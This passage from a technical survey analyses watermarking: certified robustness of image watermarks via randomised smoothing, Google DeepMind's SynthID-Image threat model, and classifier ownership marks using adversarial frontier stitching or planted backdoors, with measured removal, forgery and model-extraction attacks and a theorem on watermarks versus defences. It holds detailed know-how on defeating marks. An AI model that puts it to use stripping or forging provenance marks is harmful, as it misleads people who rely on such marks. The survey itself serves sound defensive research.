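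| Joint | 32.1 dB | 98% | 70% | 82% |
| Joint, with the mark at double strength | 28.1 dB | 100% | 78% | 89% |
| First stage only | 36.7 dB | 88% | 54% | 99% |
| Second stage only | 34.7 dB | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| Both stages | 37.0 dB | 99% | 87% | 98% |

The two-stage images are closer to the originals, so a stronger mark does not explain the gain. In the single-stage rows, robustness to one attack helped little against another. Training against gradients alone left the decoder close to chance after regeneration, and optimising only against ordinary distortions and regeneration left it at chance after the gradient attack.

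The 98% result is less reliable than it looks, because the white-box test closely resembles the attack used in training. Classifier defences have often passed such tests and then failed against attacks designed for them. A query attack still succeeded every time, although Chen and colleagues report that it lost about 15 dB of image quality.

They also give a theorem on why the second stage preserves the first stage's robustness. If an image survives every change of length up to α, and the second stage moves it by at most δ, then the triangle inequality implies that the new image survives every change up to α − δ. They measured α as 0.012 and δ as 0.007, so the new image should withstand changes of 0.005. In tests it withstood 0.010. But the theorem assumes that the first image survives every change up to α, which failed attacks can't prove.

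### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing does provide such a proof. Machine-learning researchers developed it for classifiers. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to marks in a neural network's weights, and *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to marks in text.

The 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues describes a detector for image watermarks that makes many copies of the suspect image, adds Gaussian noise to each, and decodes them. The detector counts how many bits of each decoded message match the owner's, and reports a watermark if the median count reaches a threshold.

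Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies reaches the threshold. An attacker who adds a perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most copies could have come from either image. The share that passes therefore can't change abruptly. In the worst case, the decoder's boundary is flat and at right angles to the perturbation, and the share falls to

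Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. The median stays at or above the threshold as long as more than half of the copies pass. The detector's decision is therefore safe from every perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Jiang and colleagues used 30-bit messages, a threshold of 25 matching bits, and noise with σ = 0.1. If 99% of the noisy copies pass, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233. A perturbation of length 0.1 could lower the share of passing copies to 91%, and one of length 0.2 could lower it to 63%. At length 0.233 the share could fall to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

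The same reasoning limits forgery, with p as the share of noisy copies of a clean image that fail the test. Unlike defences that rely on a key, the guarantee holds for any method of attack, even if the attacker knows the decoder, the message and the smoothing procedure. The guarantee has a small chance of error because the detector estimates p from a sample. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%.

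Smoothing each bit separately gave weaker guarantees, because it counts every vulnerable bit as lost even though a single perturbation may not be able to flip them all. More noise (a larger σ) would extend the radius if p stayed the same, but eventually the decoder misreads too many copies. Training the decoder on noisy images helped considerably against removal and slightly against forgery.

### Invisible changes outside the radius

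The radius is small compared with the changes made by ordinary image processing. The test images had 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.233 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.27 grey levels, which gives a PSNR of about 60 dB. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies passed, the allowance for sampling error would limit R to 0.32, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 57 dB.

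The guarantee covers only changes within a Euclidean radius of 0.233, and changes that viewers can't see may be larger than this. Making every pixel one grey level brighter is invisible, but the change has a length of 0.87. JPEG compression that leaves a PSNR of 35 dB makes a change of length 3.9. A viewer will hardly notice a sideways shift of one pixel, but it can make an even larger change because every edge moves.

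A change outside the radius does not necessarily remove the mark. The noise has a length of about 22, roughly 95 times the radius, and 99% of the noisy copies in the example still pass. Smoothing also helped in ordinary tests. As Jiang and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality from 99 to 20, the share of marks missed by the plain HiDDeN detector rose to 25%, while the smoothed one missed almost none. But an attacker can search for the rare harmful directions just outside the radius. Jiang and colleagues' query attack always succeeded against the smoothed detector, though it needed larger changes than against the plain one. As described earlier, Hu and colleagues evaded two certified schemes by exceeding their limits.

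Zhang and colleagues extended the guarantee to geometric changes in 2026. Their detector can randomly distort the pixel coordinates instead of adding noise to the pixel values. An affine change, such as a rotation, stretch or shift, has six parameters, and the radius limits the combined size of the changes to them. With σ = 0.1 and 99% of the votes, the radius would be 0.233, which covers a pure rotation of about nine degrees. Such a rotation alters far more pixel values than the first kind of certificate allows. To reach this radius, however, the decoder would have to read 99% of the randomly distorted copies. Each certificate also covers only pixel changes or only coordinate changes, so neither covers an attack that combines a slight rotation with faint noise.

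Like the robust training discussed earlier, certified training can make forgery easier. In StegaStamp, similar messages produce similar residuals, which a forger can exploit. The correlation between message similarity and residual similarity on faces was 0.95 with ordinary training, 0.96 with robust training and 0.97 with certified training. Zhang and colleagues warn against ranking the two protected versions, because they trained them with different kinds and amounts of noise. The certified version of StegaStamp leaked less in the forgery test, but the certified version of HiDDeN leaked more in a comparison of residuals.

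The largest practical drawback is the amount of computation. A smoothed detector that uses 10,000 noisy copies has to run its decoder 10,000 times for every image. Jiang and colleagues used only 100 copies when they tested actual attacks, because their computing resources were limited. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote would give a certified radius of no more than 0.15.

### SynthID-Image

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the design of Google DeepMind's watermarking system, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. They expect detection to run far more often than embedding, for example on social media and in web searches, so thousands of decodings per image would be hard to run. They also call worst-case training "largely unsolved". Their main aim is to make large-scale attacks require too many resources, and they enforce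 adversarial robustness only against attackers with limited information and computing power.

The threat model first specifies the attacker's goal, which may be to remove or forge a mark, steal the model, discover a secret key or alter the hidden message. It then specifies how much of the system the attacker can see, how many queries and how much computing power are available, and whether the attacker has the same image with and without the mark, which makes attacks considerably easier. The attacks are the familiar ones of adversarial examples, substitute models and regeneration.

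The danger depends on who can use the encoder and decoder. Gowal and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can obtain | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal service | Marked images and, if the company allows it, detector answers | Fewest opportunities, because the company controls queries and secrets |
| Service for other companies | Pairs of marked and unmarked images, possibly secrets | More information for an attacker |
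| Open models | The encoder, the decoder or both | Removal becomes particularly easy, so preventing forgery matters more |

Publishing one model can also endanger a private one from the same family, because attackers can use the public model as a substitute. At the time of the paper, Google offered its verification service only to trusted testers. Google can limit their queries, but this doesn't stop attacks that work without a detector.

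The system's defence is based on training with a wide range of distortions, which may include adversarial training of the decoder. Other measures address attacks that compare images. The same model, prompt and random seed should always produce exactly the same marked image, since two differently marked copies would reveal something about the pattern. An additional loss ties each mark to its image, so that copying it onto another picture should fail. Zhang and colleagues' remedy had a similar purpose but hardly reduced forgery of StegaStamp marks, and Gowal and colleagues publish no results for theirs. Gowal and colleagues also suggest storing a fingerprint of every generated image. A forger would then need a picture that contains the right message and resembles one in the database. However, the database is costly to maintain and produces more false matches as it grows.

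They had people try to break the system (red-teaming) and added the relevant attacks to an automatic benchmark. They could then see whether a change that improved image quality or robustness to ordinary edits made an attack easier. This is better than checking security once at the end, but the paper doesn't report how often any of the attacks succeeded or what resources they required. It also gives no figures for its claim that the system withstands weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models.

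The published results cover 30 ordinary transformations of 10,000 photographs, for SynthID-O, a version available to partner companies. With thresholds set for an average of 0.1% false alarms across the most severe transformations, the detectors found these shares of the marks:

| Strength of the transformation | SynthID-O | WAM, the best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |

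In the second setting, which they label "worst", Gowal and colleagues apply each transformation at its most severe. This is not a worst case in the sense of adversarial training because, as they point out, a small rotation can confuse a neural network more than a 90-degree one. The results are strong evidence that the mark survives everyday editing, but almost no evidence that it would survive a determined attacker.

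Google can retrain the decoder of a deployed watermarking system when a new attack appears, but it can't change images already in circulation. The decoder must still detect old marks, including those from an encoder with a known weakness. Gowal and colleagues therefore prioritise attacks that only a better encoder can prevent. They list security against white-box attackers as future work for open models.

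## Marking a classifier with adversarial examples, and a theorem on the limits

An owner can watermark a classifier as well as an image. A good model is expensive to train but easy to copy, so a company may suspect that a rival's online service runs a stolen copy of its model. The company usually can't inspect the rival's model and can only submit images and look at the labels. The watermark therefore has to appear in the labels the model gives to a secret set of images, which serve as the key. These images can be adversarial examples.

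### Frontier stitching

Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, described a zero-bit mark of this kind. Ordinary images would make a poor key, because all accurate classifiers give them the same labels. The owner could teach the model wrong answers to arbitrary images, but many of these would lie far from the decision boundary, and Le Merrer and colleagues expected that moving the boundary so far would harm accuracy. Near the boundary, models disagree more often and a slight adjustment is enough. The method works as follows:

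1. The owner applies the fast gradient sign method to correctly classified images.
2. The owner keeps equal numbers of "true adversaries", which the model now gets wrong, and "false adversaries", which it still gets right although the attack has pushed them towards the boundary.
3. The owner fine-tunes the model until it labels all of them correctly. The false adversaries hold the boundary in place while the true ones pull it.
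4. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the key images and counts the wrong answers.

The marked model is therefore right about images that fool other models. A copy may have changed a little since the theft, so the owner has to allow some errors. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model has an even chance of getting each key image right. The probability that it makes at most θ errors on K images is then

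P(Z ≤ θ) = 2⁻ᴷ · Σ C(K, z), summed over z from 0 to θ

where Z is the number of errors and C(K, z) is the number of ways to choose z images out of K. Keeping this below 5% allows 41 errors on 100 images or 5 on 20. (The paper gives 42 and 6, but its algorithm accepts only counts below those numbers.) A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for an accusation of theft. At one in a million, the owner could allow only 26 errors on 100 images.

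The assumption of an even chance is also optimistic, because half of the 100 key images are ones the original model classified correctly before marking. An unmarked model that gets those 50 right needs to get only 9 of the other 50 right to pass as a copy. In tests on handwritten digits, some unmarked models did pass when the perturbation was 0.025 or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None passed at 0.5, where unmarked models misclassified the key images more often.

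The mark cost little accuracy. Le Merrer and colleagues used three small networks that classified 98.4% to 99.3% of digits correctly. A key of 100 images reduced the fully connected network's accuracy by 0.8% on average and hardly affected the recurrent one. They kept only keys that the networks could learn within a set number of training passes, which favours the method somewhat. They then tried to remove the marks:

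| Attack | Network | Errors on 100 key images | Marks found | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 75% of weights to zero | Convolutional | 3.6 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Set 50% of weights to zero | Recurrent | 59.9 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Compress the weights by 75% | Fully connected | 48.4 | 8% | 95.3% |
| Fine-tune on 1,000 new adversarial examples | Convolutional | 17.8 | 100% | 98.3% |
| The same | Fully connected | 27.7 | 100% | 97.2% |
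| The same | Recurrent | 37.4 | 88% | 98.9% |

Two attacks erased the mark and still left a useful model. The good results after fine-tuning depend on the loose threshold. With a stricter limit of 26 errors, the owner would usually miss the mark in the fully connected network and almost always miss it in the recurrent one.

Le Merrer and colleagues point out that a thief without the key can't tell whether an attack has worked. But a thief who runs the suspect service sees the key images when the owner submits them. With a default perturbation of 0.25, these images are so conspicuous that the simple filter of Schöttle and colleagues would probably catch them, and the thief could then return random labels.

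### Backdoor marks

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues instead marked the model with deliberate mistakes. The owner's key is a set of trigger images, each with a chosen wrong label, and the owner plants a backdoor that makes the model give these labels. The trigger images don't have to lie near the decision boundary, and they may show none of the model's classes.

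Le Merrer and colleagues had avoided such images for fear of losing accuracy, but large networks seem to have enough spare capacity to memorise them. In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) marked a CIFAR-10 network using 100 key images for each method. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.8% with frontier stitching and to 92.5% with the backdoor.

Odd labels alone don't prove ownership, because anyone who has a model can run a targeted attack on it, collect images that it mislabels, and present them as a key. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner lock the key in a cryptographic commitment, which hides it from others and prevents the owner from changing it later. A secure scheme must also prevent anyone from preparing a key in advance that fits models they have never seen. A thief could still commit to a new key after stealing the model, so a court would have to know which commitment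 came first.

Adi and colleagues object that frontier stitching depends on transferability, and that nobody knows exactly when adversarial examples transfer or whether training can prevent it. The objection is serious because the check works only if unmarked models misclassify the owner's adversarial examples. Suppose an honest rival has trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.3, as Mądry and colleagues did. The classifier would probably label most of a key with perturbations of 0.25 correctly, and the test would then wrongly identify it as a stolen copy. The owner could raise the perturbation to 0.5, but a change that large can turn both black and white pixels the same mid-grey. A backdoor mark doesn't have this problem, because greater robustness wouldn't lead an honest model to produce the wrong labels the owner chose.

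### Removing and copying the marks

A thief who has the model's file can look for approximate keys, which are other inputs that trigger the mark, and retrain the model to ignore them. Such keys exist because networks generalise, so an image that resembles a trigger often works too. Qiu and colleagues tested three removal attacks of this type. The table gives the share of key images that still received the expected label on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

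| Removal attack | Frontier stitching | Backdoor of Adi and colleagues | SEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydra | 9% | 15% | 99% |
| MOTH | 5% | 76% | 98% |
| FeatureRE | 32% | 97% | 98% |

Frontier stitching failed every time, since even 32 correct answers out of 100 leave 68 errors. FeatureRE also damaged the stitched model, reducing its accuracy to 81%, but Dehydra lowered the accuracy of both models by less than one percentage point. MOTH, which retrains a network to increase the distance between its classes, is probably the closest of the three to adversarial training. It removed most of the stitched mark but left most of the backdoor. This fits the difference between the two marking methods, because a stitched mark consists of the exact position of the decision boundary.

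SEW is Qiu and colleagues' own backdoor mark. During training, they add noise to the trigger and give images with these noisy triggers their true labels, so that only a nearly exact key works. The thief's search then finds little to unlearn. But this also makes the key sensitive to noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the inputs left only 15% of the key images working, but it also reduced the model's accuracy to 63%, so a thief would gain little from it. Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning removed SEW only at settings that damaged the model. Qiu and colleagues did not run those two tests on the older marks.

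They also left out model extraction, in which the thief never gets the file and trains a new model on the original's answers. They argue that someone with enough data for this would rather train an independent model. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, consider it the most severe threat. They stole marked models with 50,000 queries and measured how many trigger images still worked in the copies. In the soft-label version the service returns probabilities, and in the hard-label version it returns only a class:

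| Backdoor mark | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (text stamped on images) | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| EWE (triggers mixed with normal features) | 15% | 1% | 4% |
| SSW (simulates the theft to adjust the triggers) | 90% | 72% | 35% |
| T2S | 100% | 98% | 69% |

A thief's queries are ordinary images, so the copy learns how the original classifies ordinary images. If the mark uses separate features, nothing in those answers conveys it. T2S deals with this by rehearsing the theft. The owner trains a simulated copy on the marked model's outputs, measures the copy's loss on the trigger images, and traces that loss back through the copying step to the marked model's own weights:

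θ ← θ − μ · (∂L_mark/∂θ + α · ∂L_task/∂θ)

θ is the marked model's weights and μ is the step size. L_mark is the simulated copy's loss on the triggers, L_task is the marked model's loss on normal images, and α sets the balance between them. The marked model learns to answer ordinary queries in a way that passes the mark on to copies. Copying the stolen model a second time didn't remove the mark. A thief who also had correct labels for the training data weakened it more, and only 74% of the triggers still worked on CIFAR-10.

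Mei and colleagues did not test frontier stitching, and Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an exact copy of the file. Extraction would probably erase a stitched mark, because ordinary queries reveal little about the boundary around a few dozen unusual images.

### Three games between Alice and Bob

To check for a backdoor mark, the owner submits trick images and the thief tries not to be fooled, which reverses the usual roles of attacker and defender. A thief who could always recognise trick images or answer them correctly would escape the check, and would also have a defence against adversarial examples. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024, since revised), Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues developed this idea into a theorem that every learning task has a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack, and may have more than one.

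A task consists of a distribution of ordinary inputs and a rule that gives each input its correct label, yes or no. Alice and Bob are logic circuits, and the number of gates in each limits what it can compute. The target error rate is ε.

In the watermark game, the owner, Alice, trains a classifier f with an error rate of at most ε and sends it to Bob with a batch of queries. Bob may study f before answering. The mark works if every Bob with a small budget has an error rate above 2ε on the queries and can't tell them from ordinary data. Someone who trains a model independently with Alice's larger budget must also be able to keep the error rate within 2ε. A low error rate therefore clears Bob, and a high one suggests that he copied f.

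In the defence game, Bob trains f and shows it to Alice, who chooses the queries. Bob then decides whether to raise an alarm, which he must not do on ordinary data. Whatever queries Alice sends, either Bob raises the alarm or f gets at most a fraction 7ε of them wrong.

In a transferable attack, Alice sends only queries. Every Bob within the budget must get a fraction of more than 2ε of them wrong and be unable to tell them from ordinary data, even though the budget is large enough to train a classifier with error ε. This is a much stronger requirement than the usual transfer from one network to another, because the queries must cause these errors in every model Bob could train within the budget.

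The theorem gives the players these budgets:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | Less than about √S / log S |
| Adversarial defence | Less than about √S / log S | About S |
| Transferable attack | S | S |

It also assumes that a circuit of about the smaller size can learn the task.

### Why one of the three must exist

The proof combines the games into one. Alice produces a classifier and a batch of queries, and a coin toss decides whether Bob receives her queries or ordinary data. If he receives her queries, he scores by answering them with at most 2ε errors or by raising the alarm. If he receives ordinary data, he scores by answering well without raising the alarm. He also scores if Alice's classifier is poor. Alice tries to minimise his chance of scoring. By a classic theorem of game theory, such a game has a value, which is Bob's chance of scoring when both play as well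 as possible.

If this value is at least 19/24, Bob has a strategy that does well against every Alice, and he can turn it into a defence. He trains his own classifier f and runs the strategy on the incoming queries. He raises the alarm if the strategy does, or if its answers differ from f's on more than 3ε of the queries. If there is no alarm and the strategy errs on at most 2ε of the queries, f errs on at most 5ε of them, which is within the limit of 7ε.

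If the value is below 19/24, Alice has queries that no Bob with the small budget can reliably answer or detect. If an honest trainer with the larger budget can answer them, the queries distinguish honest trainers from thieves, and Alice has a watermark. Otherwise, neither can reliably answer them, and Alice can send the queries without the classifier as a transferable attack.

The square root comes from the size of the circuit needed to play well. The best strategy may be a random mixture of an enormous number of circuits. Głuch and colleagues use a 1994 result by Lipton and Young, who showed that a random choice among roughly s · log s circuits of size s is almost as good. A single circuit containing all of these has size about s², ignoring logarithmic factors.

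The theorem's guarantees are weak. The defence only has to stay silent on ordinary data 13 times out of 24, and it may miss an attack 11 times out of 24. In the watermark game, an honest trainer passes at least 21 times out of 24 and a thief at most 19 times, so one check is weak evidence of who copied the model. The kind of scheme that exists may also change with the size of the inputs, so the formal theorem guarantees only that one of the three exists for at least a third of all sizes. The printed proof for the transferable attack also seems to have a gap. It shows that Alice's queries escape detectors with the small budget, but the theorem states this for budget S.

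### Hiding hard questions with encryption

Głuch and colleagues show that a transferable attack is possible, although one would expect unusually hard questions to look unusual. Their construction uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting them and produces an encrypted result.

The task is to label points on a circle by which side of a secret line through the centre they lie on. Half of the labelled data are readable and half are encrypted, and anyone can encrypt more points with a public key. Both players can learn the line from the readable half and then apply their classifier to encrypted points.

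Alice learns roughly where the line is, picks points very close to it and encrypts them. She mixes them with ordinary readable points in the usual proportion. Bob can't see that the encrypted points lie close to the line, so he can't tell the batch from ordinary data.

The proof sketch implies that if ε is 1%, Alice needs on the order of 100 examples to find the line to within about 1%. Suppose Bob uses 10,000 examples and gets his error on ordinary data down to about 0.1%. Alice's encrypted points all come from a band that makes up about 1% of the circle, and Bob's mistakes fall in the same band, so he gets about a tenth of those points wrong. They make up half the batch, which gives him an overall error of 5%, more than the 2% allowed.

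Alice needs the readable half of the data to find the hard points, and she needs the other half encrypted so that Bob doesn't notice that her points cluster around the line.

Alice can succeed with a smaller budget than Bob's, but with the constants in the formal proof, only when ε is below about 7 in 100 million. The main theorem covers yes-or-no tasks, whereas in this example an encrypted question has many valid encrypted answers. The example shows that such attacks are possible in a closely related setting, but it does not show that any yes-or-no tasks fall into this category.

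Głuch and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Any transferable attack yields two kinds of data that are statistically far apart but that no circuit within the budget can distinguish, so such an attack can exist only if the task is computationally hard in this sense. Cryptographers use such pairs to build pseudorandom generators, but that construction doesn't automatically apply here because producing the pairs may require examples from the task.

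### Tasks that allow a defence

Głuch and colleagues show that when a task is simple enough for its family of classifiers to have limited VC dimension, Bob can defend himself against every Alice, even one with unlimited computing power. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For lines through the centre of a circle it is 2, so the unencrypted circle task is safe, and only the encryption makes the attack possible.

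The defence uses a 2020 method by Goldwasser and others that can leave some inputs unlabelled. It examines Bob's training data together with the whole batch of queries. It leaves very few inputs unlabelled on ordinary data, and the labels it does give contain few errors on any batch Alice chooses. Bob raises the alarm if more than 2ε/3 of the batch is left unlabelled. If he doesn't, f can be wrong on the unlabelled queries and on at most another ε/2 of the batch, for a total of less than 2ε.

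The amount of data is a problem. For VC dimension d, the proof uses

N = d · log²(d) / ε³

examples, and a batch of N queries. With ε at 1%, even the circle task needs about a million of each. Modern neural networks can fit so many different labellings that, as Głuch and colleagues acknowledge, standard guarantees based on the VC dimension tell us little about them.

A watermark and a defence can coexist if they apply to different budgets. Głuch and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has 100d² points, of which a secret set of d are positive. Alice finds some positive points and trains f to call them negative. She asks Bob about these points half the time and about random points the other half. A Bob with a budget of d/100 has too few examples to tell the marked points from random ones, and if he repeats f's answers he gets all the marked points wrong. This is a small example of a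 backdoor watermark. The VC dimension is d, so a defence also exists for a Bob with a much larger budget.

However, the printed proof doesn't seem to work for an honest trainer. When d is one million, there are 100 trillion points, and the honest trainer sees at most about one in a million of them. The trainer almost certainly doesn't know that Alice's chosen points are positive, and so fails the check just as a thief would. A smaller set of points with random labels, which an honest trainer could learn completely, would probably repair the example.

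### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers only marks that show up as a classifier's mistakes. Głuch and colleagues discuss frontier stitching as a related scheme, but it doesn't fit their definition because a stolen copy gives correct answers and an independent model gives wrong ones. The theorem also doesn't cover image watermarks, since it concerns marked classifiers and queries that carry no message.

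The theorem lets Alice send any inputs that pass as ordinary data, however different from an existing image, so it doesn't directly concern small changes to pixels either. Most images from standard attacks wouldn't pass, because a steganalyser like that of Bonnet and colleagues can recognise them. A defence in this sense can simply raise an alarm, so its existence doesn't mean that anyone can build a classifier that labels altered images correctly.

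Detecting a mark and removing it are also separate problems. Głuch and colleagues cite backdoors that no efficient test can find but that simple methods similar to randomised smoothing can remove. They don't extend the theorem to models that generate text or images, where producing a good answer and recognising one can differ greatly in difficulty.

Głuch and colleagues do offer defenders a rule of thumb. If an attacker has a computing budget of T, a budget of about T², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. This follows from the computation needed to play the game well. The rule indicates how large a successful defence might have to be, but not how to find it, because the proof uses every possible circuit of a given size. Głuch and colleagues only suggest that iterative methods for solving large games might find good strategies.

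The budgets are also enormous in practice. The theorem requires T to be large enough to train the classifier. If training takes one second on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, then T² is 10³⁰ operations, which would take a million such processors about 30 years.

The failure of one procedure with budget T² is not enough to conclude that a transferable attack exists, although Głuch and colleagues treat it as evidence for one. Another procedure of the same size might succeed as a defence. Even if no defence exists, the theorem allows either a watermark or a transferable attack. A defender would also have to rule out the watermark, for example by showing that honest trainers with the larger budget can't answer the queries either.
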